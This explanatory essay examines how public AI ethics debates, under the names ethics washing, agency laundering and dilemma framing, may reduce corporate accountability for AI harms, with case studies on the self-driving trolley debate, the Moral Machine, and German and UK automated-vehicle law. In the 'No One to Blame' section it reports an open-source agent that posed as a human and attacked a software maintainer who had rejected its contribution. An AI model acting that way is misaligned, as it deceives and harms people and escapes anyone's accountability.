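# How public ethics debates can launder corporate responsibility for AI harms

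## The claim, its terms and how to test it

When an AI product injures someone, people ask what its maker did wrong and what society should allow such products to do. Critics of the technology industry say that companies benefit when public attention moves from the first question to the second. They argue that a company ends up answering for less of its own conduct when it talks at length about the moral dilemmas its technology poses for everyone. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have argued over this charge since about 2018, mostly under the names *ethics washing* and *agency laundering*.

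In an invented case that illustrates the pattern, a company runs small delivery robots on city pavements. One evening a robot knocks down a woman who has crouched to tie her child's shoe, and she breaks a hip. Months earlier, the company's engineers had reported that the robot's sensors miss people who crouch at dusk, and a manager had put off the repair. The company expresses sympathy, but adds that no technology is free of risk, that the robots take vans off the road, and that society must decide which trade-offs it accepts. It offers to pay for a public forum on the subject.

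That reply is an example of *dilemma framing*, which means presenting a harm as a hard moral question without an agreed answer rather than as a possible breach of duty. Everything in the reply may be true, since pavement robots do benefit some people and put others at risk, and reasonable people will weigh those effects differently. But we can find out whether the company should have repaired a fault it knew about without settling that disagreement.

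The critics' claim is strongest when it accuses nobody of lying. The law already has names for what may have happened to the woman. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm, and *product liability* is a maker's liability for harm from a defective product or inadequate warnings. Both concern what the company did, but the company replies by talking about what people in general think. In this version of the claim, reporters, officials and philosophers take up the general question in good faith because it is a real one, and the debate drags on because people disagree. Legislators wait for agreement before they write a rule. Jurors and regulators come to see the case as a matter on which reasonable people differ, when they might have seen it as a repair made too late. The company therefore answers for less than it would have if nobody had raised the general question.

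That last step is a causal claim, and critics often leave it unproved. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, describes such narratives as "a way to escape from legal regulation", partly because they suit the business model of large technology companies. This gives companies a motive to promote them, but it does not show that any regulator held back. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, offer a mechanism. People have limited attention for public policy, so a moral story about how individuals ought to behave often crowds out a political story about laws and remedies. They take this from research on the climate debate, where talk of personal consumption competed with talk of regulation. Only evidence from AI cases can show whether the same happens with AI.

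### Kinds of responsibility

Whether the robot company "answers for less" depends on which kind of responsibility is meant. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the kinds in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with the story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the loss of life and property. Later papers that adapt Hart's distinctions to computing include *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

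The captain has *causal responsibility* because any explanation of the wreck must include his drinking. This carries no blame by itself, since a storm or a machine can also have it. He has *role responsibility* because a captain's job is to foresee dangers to the ship and avoid them. Porter and colleagues divide role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and hold that an AI system can have only tasks. To be blamed, the captain must also have had the capacity to act otherwise and access to the relevant facts. The judgement may change if an extreme clinical anxiety drove him to drink. If he meets all these conditions, he has *moral responsibility*, which means other people can rightly ask him to explain and justify the wreck, and can blame him for it.

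The political scientist Mark Bovens defines *accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on this definition. A captain who tells his friends the whole story in a bar has explained his conduct, but they cannot hold him accountable in this sense because they cannot take away his licence.

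*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to accept punishment for it. It can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy. In Hart's story, for example, the shipping company pays even though its directors may have done nothing wrong. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country such as England or the United States, a victim has to show that the other party owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm was within the scope of the duty.

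The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers frequently confuse responsibility with liability, and the confusion causes practical problems. If the robot company pays the injured woman on condition that nobody discloses why the repair was late, it has met its liability but escaped accountability. Suppose instead that its chief executive discusses the trade-offs on a dozen conference panels and the company pays nothing. The panels resemble accountability because they consist of questions and answers, but they cannot fine anyone or order a recall.

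### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues describe how a person can dodge demands for an explanation. In their example, a department chair at an imaginary university has authority over the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She could do it alone, but the colleagues who teach the subject would be angry with her. So she hands the decision to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. When the phlogiston scholars complain, she replies that the committee decided.

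Someone launders their agency, on this account, when five conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some domain.
2. They make sure that another process, person or body has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. They credit that process, person or body, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. They thereby obscure how far they themselves caused what happened.
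5. As a result they fail to account adequately for events for which they are morally responsible.

The chair meets all five. She is responsible for the curriculum. The committee's work is a cause of the abolition, which would not have happened without it. By appointing a committee, she implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly and might surprise her, which hides that she arranged the result. Her colleagues can now ask her only why she set up a committee, when they have a right to hear why she wanted to be rid of their subject. Abolishing phlogiston studies may well have been the right decision, but laundering is a separate wrong, and a company can commit it even where it has broken no other duty.

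Delegation is not laundering when it is honest. In a variant of the story, the chair knows that any full committee will have a majority against phlogiston studies, but she delegates because she believes in democratic departments. She then has to explain only her decision to delegate. Rubel and colleagues draw a similar line between two practices of Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's app reminds drivers that they are close to their earnings goal for the shift, which is not laundering because the company has openly described this as an incentive. The app also prompts drivers to work at times when it predicts higher "surge" prices, and this does count as laundering. Drivers who respond add to the supply and so help to make the higher price disappear. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said "The market is setting the price," although Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the prompts.

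Most of the conditions still hold for the robot company if a public debate replaces the committee. The company is responsible for the safety of its robots. It credits society's deliberation with qualities that few people want to argue against, such as openness and democratic legitimacy. The talk of trade-offs obscures the postponed repair, and people who ask about the repair hear about the future of cities.

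The claim is weakest on condition 2. The committee did end phlogiston studies, but a debate that begins after the collision did not cause the woman's injury. If the domain is her injury, the company has changed the subject, which may be evasive but falls short of agency laundering.

The condition can hold if the domain is wider than the single injury. A debate about whom a machine should protect may shape a design rule, which then helps cause or prevent later injuries. A debate about acceptable risk may give a legislature a reason to delay a bill, and the delay helps determine whether the next victim can sue. Companies also have less foresight than the chair, who knew how her committee would decide. A company cannot know how a society will resolve a moral dilemma, but it can be fairly confident that the society will take a long time. If the company faces a pending rule, it may benefit as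 much from a long debate as from a favourable one.

Rubel and colleagues do not settle whether a process this large can launder anyone's agency. People they discussed the idea with asked about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which the prime minister, David Cameron, called partly to ease tensions within his own party. Cameron later pointed out that he had promised the vote and that parliament had legislated for it. Rubel and colleagues let the reader decide whether this adequately accounts for his own part. They also allow that someone might launder agency unintentionally, so evidence that a company was sincere would not rule out laundering.

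### Ethics washing and the barriers to accountability

While agency laundering concerns the explanation someone owes for what has happened, *ethics washing* concerns the rules. It means displaying ethical concern in place of binding limits on one's conduct, or to prevent such limits. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge in May 2018. He complains that governments and companies had come to treat ethics as the easy option when they could not or would not regulate. He writes that in this world "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'"

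He describes a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. She took no responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed it on the British government. The anecdote shows a speaker changing the subject, but not that a regulator treated DeepMind more gently as a result.

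Wagner also criticizes the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why it didn't call for those existing rights to be implemented instead. As ethical guidance, they became "potential fundamental rights" that nobody could claim or sue over. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the expert group behind the guidelines, later attacked the process too. Wagner still thinks an ethical framework can be worth taking seriously, and he proposes six minimum criteria for one, including independent outside oversight, a ban on substituting ethics for rights, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. In a later article, Wagner and a co-author find the underlying complaint in work from almost forty years earlier by the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who objected to a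 turn to ethics that glosses over conflicts of power.

Companies had ways to avoid accountability for computer systems well before anyone talked about AI ethics. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, and in 2022 Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues updated them for machine learning.

The problem of *many hands* is that so many people build a system that no one of them seems to have caused the harm. One company trains a general model, another adapts it, and a third uses it for a task the first never had in mind. *Bugs* are errors that developers present as inevitable. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes mistakes. If a tumour detector is right 94 per cent of the time, its developers can attribute each missed tumour to the expected 6 per cent error rate.

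With the *computer as scapegoat*, people blame the machine as though it had intentions, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, see a current form of this in calling AI models "agents", which can move blame from companies to neural networks. The scapegoat can also be human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for operators who take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, in which the software industry claims strong property rights in its products but disclaims liability for them in the terms of service.

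None of the four is an ethical debate, but a company can turn a technical fault into one. Northpointe sold COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that its scores were biased by race. As Cooper and colleagues recount, the company blamed the fact that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to a measure that showed no bias, instead of treating the finding as an error. The definitions are indeed incompatible, but that does not justify a company's choice of which one a tool for criminal courts should satisfy.

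Cooper and colleagues recommend *strict liability*, under which certain victims receive compensation without having to show that anyone was at fault. This rule would also make dilemma framing much less effective in court. The robot company would have to pay whether or not it took reasonable care, so its views on reasonable trade-offs would matter little.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than evasion. A *responsibility gap* is the alleged situation in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. He argued that blame presupposes control, and that a machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour during use, so neither its maker nor its owner can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.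 He argued that blaming the maker would be unjust because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025).

Other philosophers reply that we should look for control in people's decisions about the toy rather than in its movements. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) presents Sven Nyholm's version of this reply. He holds that AI systems act in partnership with people, and that responsibility can go to the users and to the developers who design and supervise the systems. Rubel and colleagues imagine that the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. The manufacturer had complete control over that decision. The toy's unpredictability then counts against the company, since a maker who cannot foresee what a toy will do has a reason to test it for longer or keep it off the market. Rubel and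 colleagues argue that a manufacturer that responded to the injury by claiming a responsibility gap would be laundering its agency, because it would be using the machine's opacity to hide its decision to sell.

They leave open whether genuine gaps exist, and researchers disagree. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think that no one can close the gap, with "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. Matthias has not used the idea to excuse companies. He argued in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

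Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) defend a more institutional version in *No One to Blame*. Drawing on earlier literature and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they argue that certain arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries. They apply the argument to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent, using a made-up human identity, attacked a software project maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the person who ran the agent. They found 17 of the 20 conditions that, in their view, make accountability unachievable.

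The argument supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. Nguyen and colleagues say that effort fails while the arrangement persists, but people can change the arrangement, for example by requiring whoever runs an agent to register. They also cite research on organisations that benefit from unaccountability and work to maintain it. So even when nobody can answer for a particular harm, it is still fair to ask who set up the arrangement.

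### Two objections

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies have used the word "ethics" to fight regulation. But she thinks the backlash against ethics washing has led people to see moral philosophy as a public-relations façade, a rival to political organising, or academic talk with no bearing on practice. She calls this "ethics bashing" and defends ethics as a mode of inquiry that can be used to question any practice, including self-regulation.

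The slide she describes does happen. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post, calls it naïve to think that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics, and says that they typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project. The post relies on a general belief about capitalists where it should use evidence about a particular company.

Still, the claim about laundering can hold without the contempt. It depends on ethical inquiry, because somebody has to work out what care is reasonable before a court can say that a company fell short of it. Green (2021) frames the dispute better, arguing that the dividing line in technology ethics is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it. Bietti's warning does mean that any fair test must be one that a public ethics debate could pass.

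Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raises a different objection in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026). He disapproves of ethics washing but thinks its critics flatter themselves. Insofar as AI is bad, he writes, "its badness is our badness", and condemning it lets people avoid looking at their own habits. He calls this "us-washing". He recalls a notice taped to the back of a station cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change, and suggests that a species that invented smiling to order should not be surprised to have invented chatbots that commiserate. He explicitly includes consumers in the blame, and argues that blaming greedy producers alone would also be us-washing.

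This is plausible as a remark about culture, since people who want an endlessly obliging companion help to create the market for one. But sharing a common taste does not give someone a duty to prevent the harm that follows from it. A general liking for cheap and fast delivery may help to explain why the manager postponed the repair, but it gave the woman on the pavement no power to order it. A company may also use "we are all to blame" to avoid responsibility, just as it can use "society must decide". Maitra and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes in a confident tone above a line telling users to check important information, which leaves users to catch its errors. They do not excuse users altogether, and they think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited AI-generated falsehoods. Those lawyers had a professional duty to check and the means to do it. A company's share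 of responsibility for a harm should likewise depend on its duty to prevent that harm and its means of doing so.

### Five questions and three verdicts

Neither the critics nor the objectors can win by general argument, because what a debate did to a company's responsibility is a matter of fact that varies from case to case. Five questions bring out the facts:

1. Who had the duty and the power to prevent the harm?
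2. Who raised the ethical question, and who paid for or used the debate?
3. Which binding rule or legal claim was live, and was it dropped, delayed, narrowed or defeated?
4. What shows that the debate contributed to that?
5. Could an outsider enforce what the debate produced?

The first question is whether anyone had both the duty and the power to act, because framing the matter as a dilemma tends to hide it. If nobody had both, the company may be right that the matter is open, and debating it relieves no one of responsibility. Funding shows that a company has an interest in the debate but proves nothing about the debate's effects. A company can pay for an honest inquiry, as with the democratic chair, and it can also benefit from a debate that independent academics started.

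The third question is needed because a debate cannot displace liability that was never in prospect. The critic therefore has to name the bill, lawsuit, investigation or existing rule that the debate weakened.

Showing that the debate contributed is the hardest part. Timing alone is weak evidence, since bills also fail because of lobbying, cost and elections. Better evidence would be a legislator citing the unsettled ethics as the reason for waiting, an internal document setting out the strategy, or a court judgment adopting the company's framing. Experiments can show whether a framing changes whom people blame, but not whether it changed a particular law. The same standard applies when a company credits its ethics programme with making a product safer, or a philosopher credits a debate with producing a statute.

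The last question distinguishes promises from duties. A company can withdraw a published principle at any time, but a victim, a regulator or a court can invoke a statute against the company's wishes. This is the difference between Wagner's "potential" rights and actual ones.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts, which the delivery robot example can illustrate. Suppose the city council drafts a rule banning robots with known sensor faults, then shelves it, saying it is waiting for the company's forum to report. The forum never reports, and the rule lapses. Here the debate *replaced* liability. Suppose instead that the forum meets for a year while the woman sues, her lawyers obtain the engineers' warnings, and a jury finds the company negligent without hearing about trade-offs. The debate then *ran beside* liability. The same verdict applies if a rule failed but nobody can connect its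 failure to the debate. Finally, suppose people at the forum ask why the repair took so long, the council takes up the question, and a new ordinance requires operators to fix reported faults and lets injured pedestrians sue if they don't. The debate then *led to* liability, even though the company paid for the venue.

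## The trolley problem in the debate on self-driving cars

The best-known public debate about the ethics of AI concerns a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and must hit one person or another. Newspapers began covering it around 2015, a year before the first death in a car that was steering itself. If a moral dilemma can draw attention away from what companies do, this one could easily have done so.

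The debate took its central example from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In a second version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Philippa Foot published the first case of this kind in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson named it the *trolley problem* in 1976. About 90 per cent of people in surveys would pull the switch, as Casey notes in *Amoral Machines* (2017), but most think it wrong to push the man. Either act kills one person to save five, so philosophers try to explain why one seems permissible and the other does not. They use such cases to test moral principles, such as the principle that killing is worse than letting die.

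The trolley problem is easy to adapt to a self-driving car. Several pedestrians run into the street, and the car can avoid them only by turning onto the pavement, where it will kill someone else. A human driver would react by reflex, but the car follows software that people wrote or trained months earlier, so its reaction looks like a moral decision that somebody had time to think about. Philosophers imagined such cases well before the cars existed. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls a self-driving ambulance that Frances Kamm described in 1996. Someone had to program it in advance either to put speed to the hospital first, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so.

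At this stage, the comparison with the trolley problem did not excuse manufacturers from responsibility. Patrick Lin, one of the first philosophers to apply trolley cases to cars, argued that designers have time to get the decision right and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. Roff quotes him in *The folly of trolleys* (2018) but rejects the comparison.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators launched the *Moral Machine*, an online game based on the thought experiment. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

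Each screen showed a self-driving car about to crash and two possible outcomes. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred, and each session had 13 dilemmas.

The dilemmas varied nine factors. The car could stay on course or swerve, and spare passengers or pedestrians, humans or pets, more people or fewer, women or men, the young or the old, the fit or the less fit, people of higher or lower social status, and people crossing legally or jaywalkers. Because each dilemma varied several factors at once, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed the chance that users would spare a character, averaged over the other factors.

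Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Users had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries.

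Awad and colleagues wanted to start "a global conversation" in which people would tell companies and policymakers what they prefer. They argued that even a solution all ethicists agreed on would be useless if the public disliked it and refused to use the cars. They did not ask lawmakers to adopt the results, but in the article's manuscript they hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold public consultations. Their participants were volunteers, so the sample may not represent any country's population. The game also presented every death as certain, which they called technologically unrealistic.

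The Moral Machine shows how framing a crash as a dilemma can protect a company, though nobody designed it for that purpose. When brakes fail on a real road, investigators ask whether the maker built them badly, whether the owner neglected them, and whether the software should have detected the fault sooner. Users of the game cannot raise these questions, because the brake failure is a given and they can only choose who should die.

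### What the dilemma leaves out

Philosophers deliberately leave questions of responsibility out of the trolley problem. When a student asks whether you would go to prison for pushing the man off the bridge, Nyholm writes, the teacher usually says to set that aside and consider only what is right. This makes sense for isolating a principle in a classroom, but Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that nobody can set legal and moral responsibility aside when a real car crashes. People immediately asked who was responsible when a Google test car hit a bus in 2016, and when a man died that year in a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Google accepted part of the responsibility, while Tesla denied any.

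Nyholm and Smids also pointed out that the bystander knows exactly what each choice will do, whereas a car's designer has to work with risks. Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen have since added that the people on the tracks are equally innocent. In traffic, one person's recklessness often creates the danger, and it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

Allen Wood's criticism of trolley cases in general comes closest to the charge of laundering. He holds that the only real moral issue in many of them is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. He cites the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whom she would save if there were only one lifeboat and asked why nobody had provided more. For a carmaker, the equivalent question is why its car was going too fast to stop, or why it detected the pedestrian so late.

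Roff reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the engineering. She expects self-driving cars to rely on a mathematical model called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. A car's sensors have a limited range and other vehicles block their view, so the car can't determine the exact state of the world. It works instead with a *belief*, a set of probabilities for the states the world might be in. It then follows a *policy*, a rule that links each belief to an action. The best policy is the one that is expected to earn the most reward over the whole sequence of actions. Roff thinks engineers make the important moral choices when they define this reward, because they must decide how to weigh safety against other goals and how to allow for uncertainty.

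A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why these weights matter. Suppose the car's sensors detect a pedestrian at the kerb, and the software estimates a 2 per cent chance that the pedestrian will step out. Slowing down would remove the danger but carries a penalty of one unit for lost time and comfort. If the engineers have set the penalty for hitting a person at 1,000 units, the expected penalty for driving on is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, so the car slows down. If they have set it at 40 units, the expected penalty is only 0.8 units, so the car keeps its speed. Neither case involves a dilemma, but the second car will sooner or later hit someone the first would have avoided.

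Roff does not clearly say who should answer for the result. She thinks it reasonable to question the engineers who chose a car's objectives, but she also cites Matthias's work on the responsibility gap and writes that the people behind a learning car have at best "mediated and distanced (if any) responsibility" for its behaviour. A company could quote that sentence in its defence. Her example of the reward suggests that engineers have more responsibility than that, since they choose the weights directly even if they cannot predict each manoeuvre.

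Another objection is that self-driving software makes the same choice in every car that runs it. "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster*. An answer that seems acceptable for one driver on one occasion may be terrible as a rule. If every car swerved away from children even when it would hit an old person instead, children could run about safely in a busy supermarket car park, while old people would risk their lives by going shopping. If every car mounted the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. She also argues that a rule that gives jaywalkers less protection amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking.

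Jaques adds in a note that, according to historians, carmakers invented the concept of jaywalking. If so, the game's jaywalking factor comes from an earlier attempt to shift responsibility for road deaths from carmakers and drivers to the people hit by cars. She would rather add crossings and guardrails and improve sightlines so that hard choices seldom arise, though she admits that some would remain.

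Casey doubts that companies will consult moral philosophy at all. He imagines five teenagers who chase a ball into the path of a self-driving car. The car can hit them, or it can swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Under strict liability, swerving is cheaper because the company compensates one victim instead of five. If the law instead rejected claims from anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, the company would owe the teenagers nothing and would save money if the car hit them. The moral facts are the same under both rules. Casey expects that such machines "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability", and concludes that citizens should focus on the liability rules.

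Casey deduces this from economic theory and offers only modest evidence, such as Tesla's decision to tie Autopilot's speed closely to the legal limit. He concedes that insurance, bad publicity and unpredictable courts would complicate the calculation. But if he is even partly right, liability rules affect how cars drive as well as who pays after a crash. A debate that delayed such a rule could then help cause injuries, which would bring it closer to agency laundering.

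### Speed and stopping distance

A car's speed is the simplest example of a choice that somebody makes long before an emergency. The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is the rate at which braking slows the car. The first part is the distance it covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The second part grows with the square of the speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the braking distance.

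Assume a dry road, a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements of any particular car.

| | At 30 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the brakes act | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 4.3 m | 12.1 m |
| Total stopping distance | 8.5 m | 19.0 m |

A child steps into the road 15 metres ahead. The slower car stops with more than 6 metres to spare. The faster car hits her at about 29 km/h, almost as fast as the slower car was going when she appeared. If she had stepped out more than 19 metres ahead, both cars would have stopped in time. Between 8.5 and 19 metres, only the faster car would hit her. If children were equally likely to step out at any point in those 19 metres, driving at 30 km/h would prevent more than half of the faster car's collisions.

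If the slower car stays in its lane, a collision is unavoidable only when a person appears within 8.5 metres of it. Even then, there is a trolley problem only if the car has room to swerve and would hit somebody else by doing so. Nyholm reports Rebecca Davnall's argument that a car with working brakes is always safest if it brakes hard and does not swerve, which would leave still fewer cases. The Moral Machine example removes this option by assuming that the brakes have failed.

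If the software takes a second longer to recognise the child, even the slower car hits her, at about 20 km/h. Whoever approved that software made a decision about her safety, although no one at the company considered whether to hit her or somebody else.

Choosing a speed also involves a moral trade-off. A 5-kilometre journey takes 6 minutes at a steady 50 km/h and 10 minutes at 30 km/h, and people may reasonably disagree about how much added safety would justify the extra four minutes. But the decision-makers are identifiable. Legislators set the speed limit, the company chooses a speed within it, and a court can ask whether that speed was reasonable for the road.

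### The defence of trolley cases

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, think that Nyholm and Smids's objections about liability and uncertainty apply to traditional trolley cases but do not rule out using trolley cases at all. The traditional cases usually ignore both factors, but a philosopher can invent one in which the switch has only an 80 per cent chance of working, or in which the person who pulls it will have to pay damages.

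Basl and Behrends still deny that trolley cases tell designers how a car should behave in a crash. Their argument draws on *machine learning*, in which programmers train software on examples instead of writing each instruction by hand. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half of the training examples to show unavoidable accidents. The other replies that such accidents are very rare, and that training on so many of them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and lead it into more accidents. If she is right, they should leave the accidents out. Their car might then, in rare cases, hit five people where it could have hit one, even though the programmers followed the principle of saving the most lives. On this view, a trolley case can help to test a principle, but designers have to apply the principle to everything the car does.

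Other defenders find the comparison more useful. Geoff Keeling likens trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which leaves out details of real gases to show how certain quantities relate. A trolley case can likewise make our priorities clear even if it never happens. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find useful distinctions in the early papers by Foot and Thomson, especially the one between people already involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not.

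In his later review, Nyholm sides with the moderates and recommends that philosophers use trolley cases alongside legal reasoning and other methods. He argues that even those who reject the comparison benefit from it, because explaining why it fails helps them see what matters about real crashes. This is true of his own work with Smids, but it is a weak defence. Any bad analogy becomes useful in this sense once somebody has criticised it well, so that usefulness is no evidence that this one deserved so much attention.

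Some critics want to take the question away from ethicists. Johannes Himmelreich proposes a political solution because he expects people to keep disagreeing, and John Harris prefers slow legal and moral deliberation to the public's gut reactions. A company could welcome either proposal as a reason to wait. Whether waiting would benefit the company depends on what lawmakers do in the meantime.

### The German commission and the law of 2021

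The German government took up the dilemma through an ethics commission appointed by its transport minister. The commission first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and the head of the national federation of consumer organisations. They also included a member of Daimler's management board and Volkswagen's head of research and development. The transport ministry, then the BMVI, published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

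The commission wanted, above all, to keep cars out of dilemmas. Under rule 5, designers must use every practical means to prevent critical situations, from better sensors and brakes to limits on where the car may drive. If harm is unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. In rule 8 the commission held that a real choice between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation to program an ethically unquestionable answer. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable. Programmers cannot turn that judgement, which a court can make afterwards, into a general instruction in advance.

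Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another and forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who had no part in it. The commission said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the ban on age distinctions clashes with one of the strongest preferences in their data.

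The commission dealt with responsibility in the next two rules. Under rule 10, accountability shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the technology, and to the bodies that make decisions about infrastructure, policy and law. Under rule 11, liability for damage caused by an active automated driving system follows the same principles as other product liability, and companies must keep monitoring and improving systems they have already delivered.

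One passage in the commission's explanation is more favourable to manufacturers. The members had classified every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, and then asked whether manufacturers would be liable for all of them. They drew a comparison with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, they wrote, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. They concluded that automated systems create no "special liability risks" for manufacturers that meet this standard. The standard is more lenient than the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues recommend, and the carmakers on the commission had an obvious interest in it. But it does not excuse a careless company, and the report was advisory and did not bind the courts.

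The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them, and they recommended further study. This disagreement could have given a government an excuse to delay, but Germany's first law on automated driving took effect on 21 June 2017, the day after the report came out, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017). The trade magazine Traffic Technology Today reported that the cabinet then adopted a plan to implement the commission's results.

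In July 2021 Germany passed a second law, which covers cars that need no driver within an approved area. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, describe it as the first comprehensive national law on the subject. The car must have an accident-prevention system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must ignore personal characteristics. These requirements closely match rules 7 and 9. When something goes wrong, the car must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights.

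The law also assigns duties to specific parties. The manufacturer must assess risks, detect hacking and provide training, and the owner must maintain and update the vehicle. A human supervisor, whom the law calls the "technical oversight", must be able to switch off the automated driving remotely. The federal motor transport authority can demand the car's data, including for accident research.

The match between the rules and the law is better evidence of influence than timing alone, but it leaves room for doubt. Lütge sat on the ethics commission, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance. Kriebitz and colleagues themselves say that the commission's rules largely reflected the Constitutional Court's existing positions on dignity and equality. In a 2006 case about the Aviation Security Act, the court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, so legislators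 might have written much the same clauses without a commission. Kriebitz and colleagues also think the law handles unavoidable accidents poorly, so five years of argument had not resolved the dilemma, but Parliament still imposed duties on manufacturers.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The British parliament took a different route with the Automated Vehicles Act, which it passed on 20 May 2024. *UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a briefing by the law firm HFW, traces the act largely to a 2022 joint report by the law reform commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland.

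The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the *user-in-charge*, which section 46 defines as a person in an authorised automated vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains that the company behind the vehicle, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is primarily responsible for offences that arise from the driving during that time, such as running a red light. This removes one source of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since the person in the seat no longer takes the blame for the car's driving.

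This change did not take effect when the act passed. Only Part 7, on general matters, applied immediately, and nearly everything else depends on later regulations, according to the act's commencement note. Most of Part 5, which sets up permits for automated passenger services, has applied since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology law. Restrictions on how companies may advertise driving features will follow on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026).

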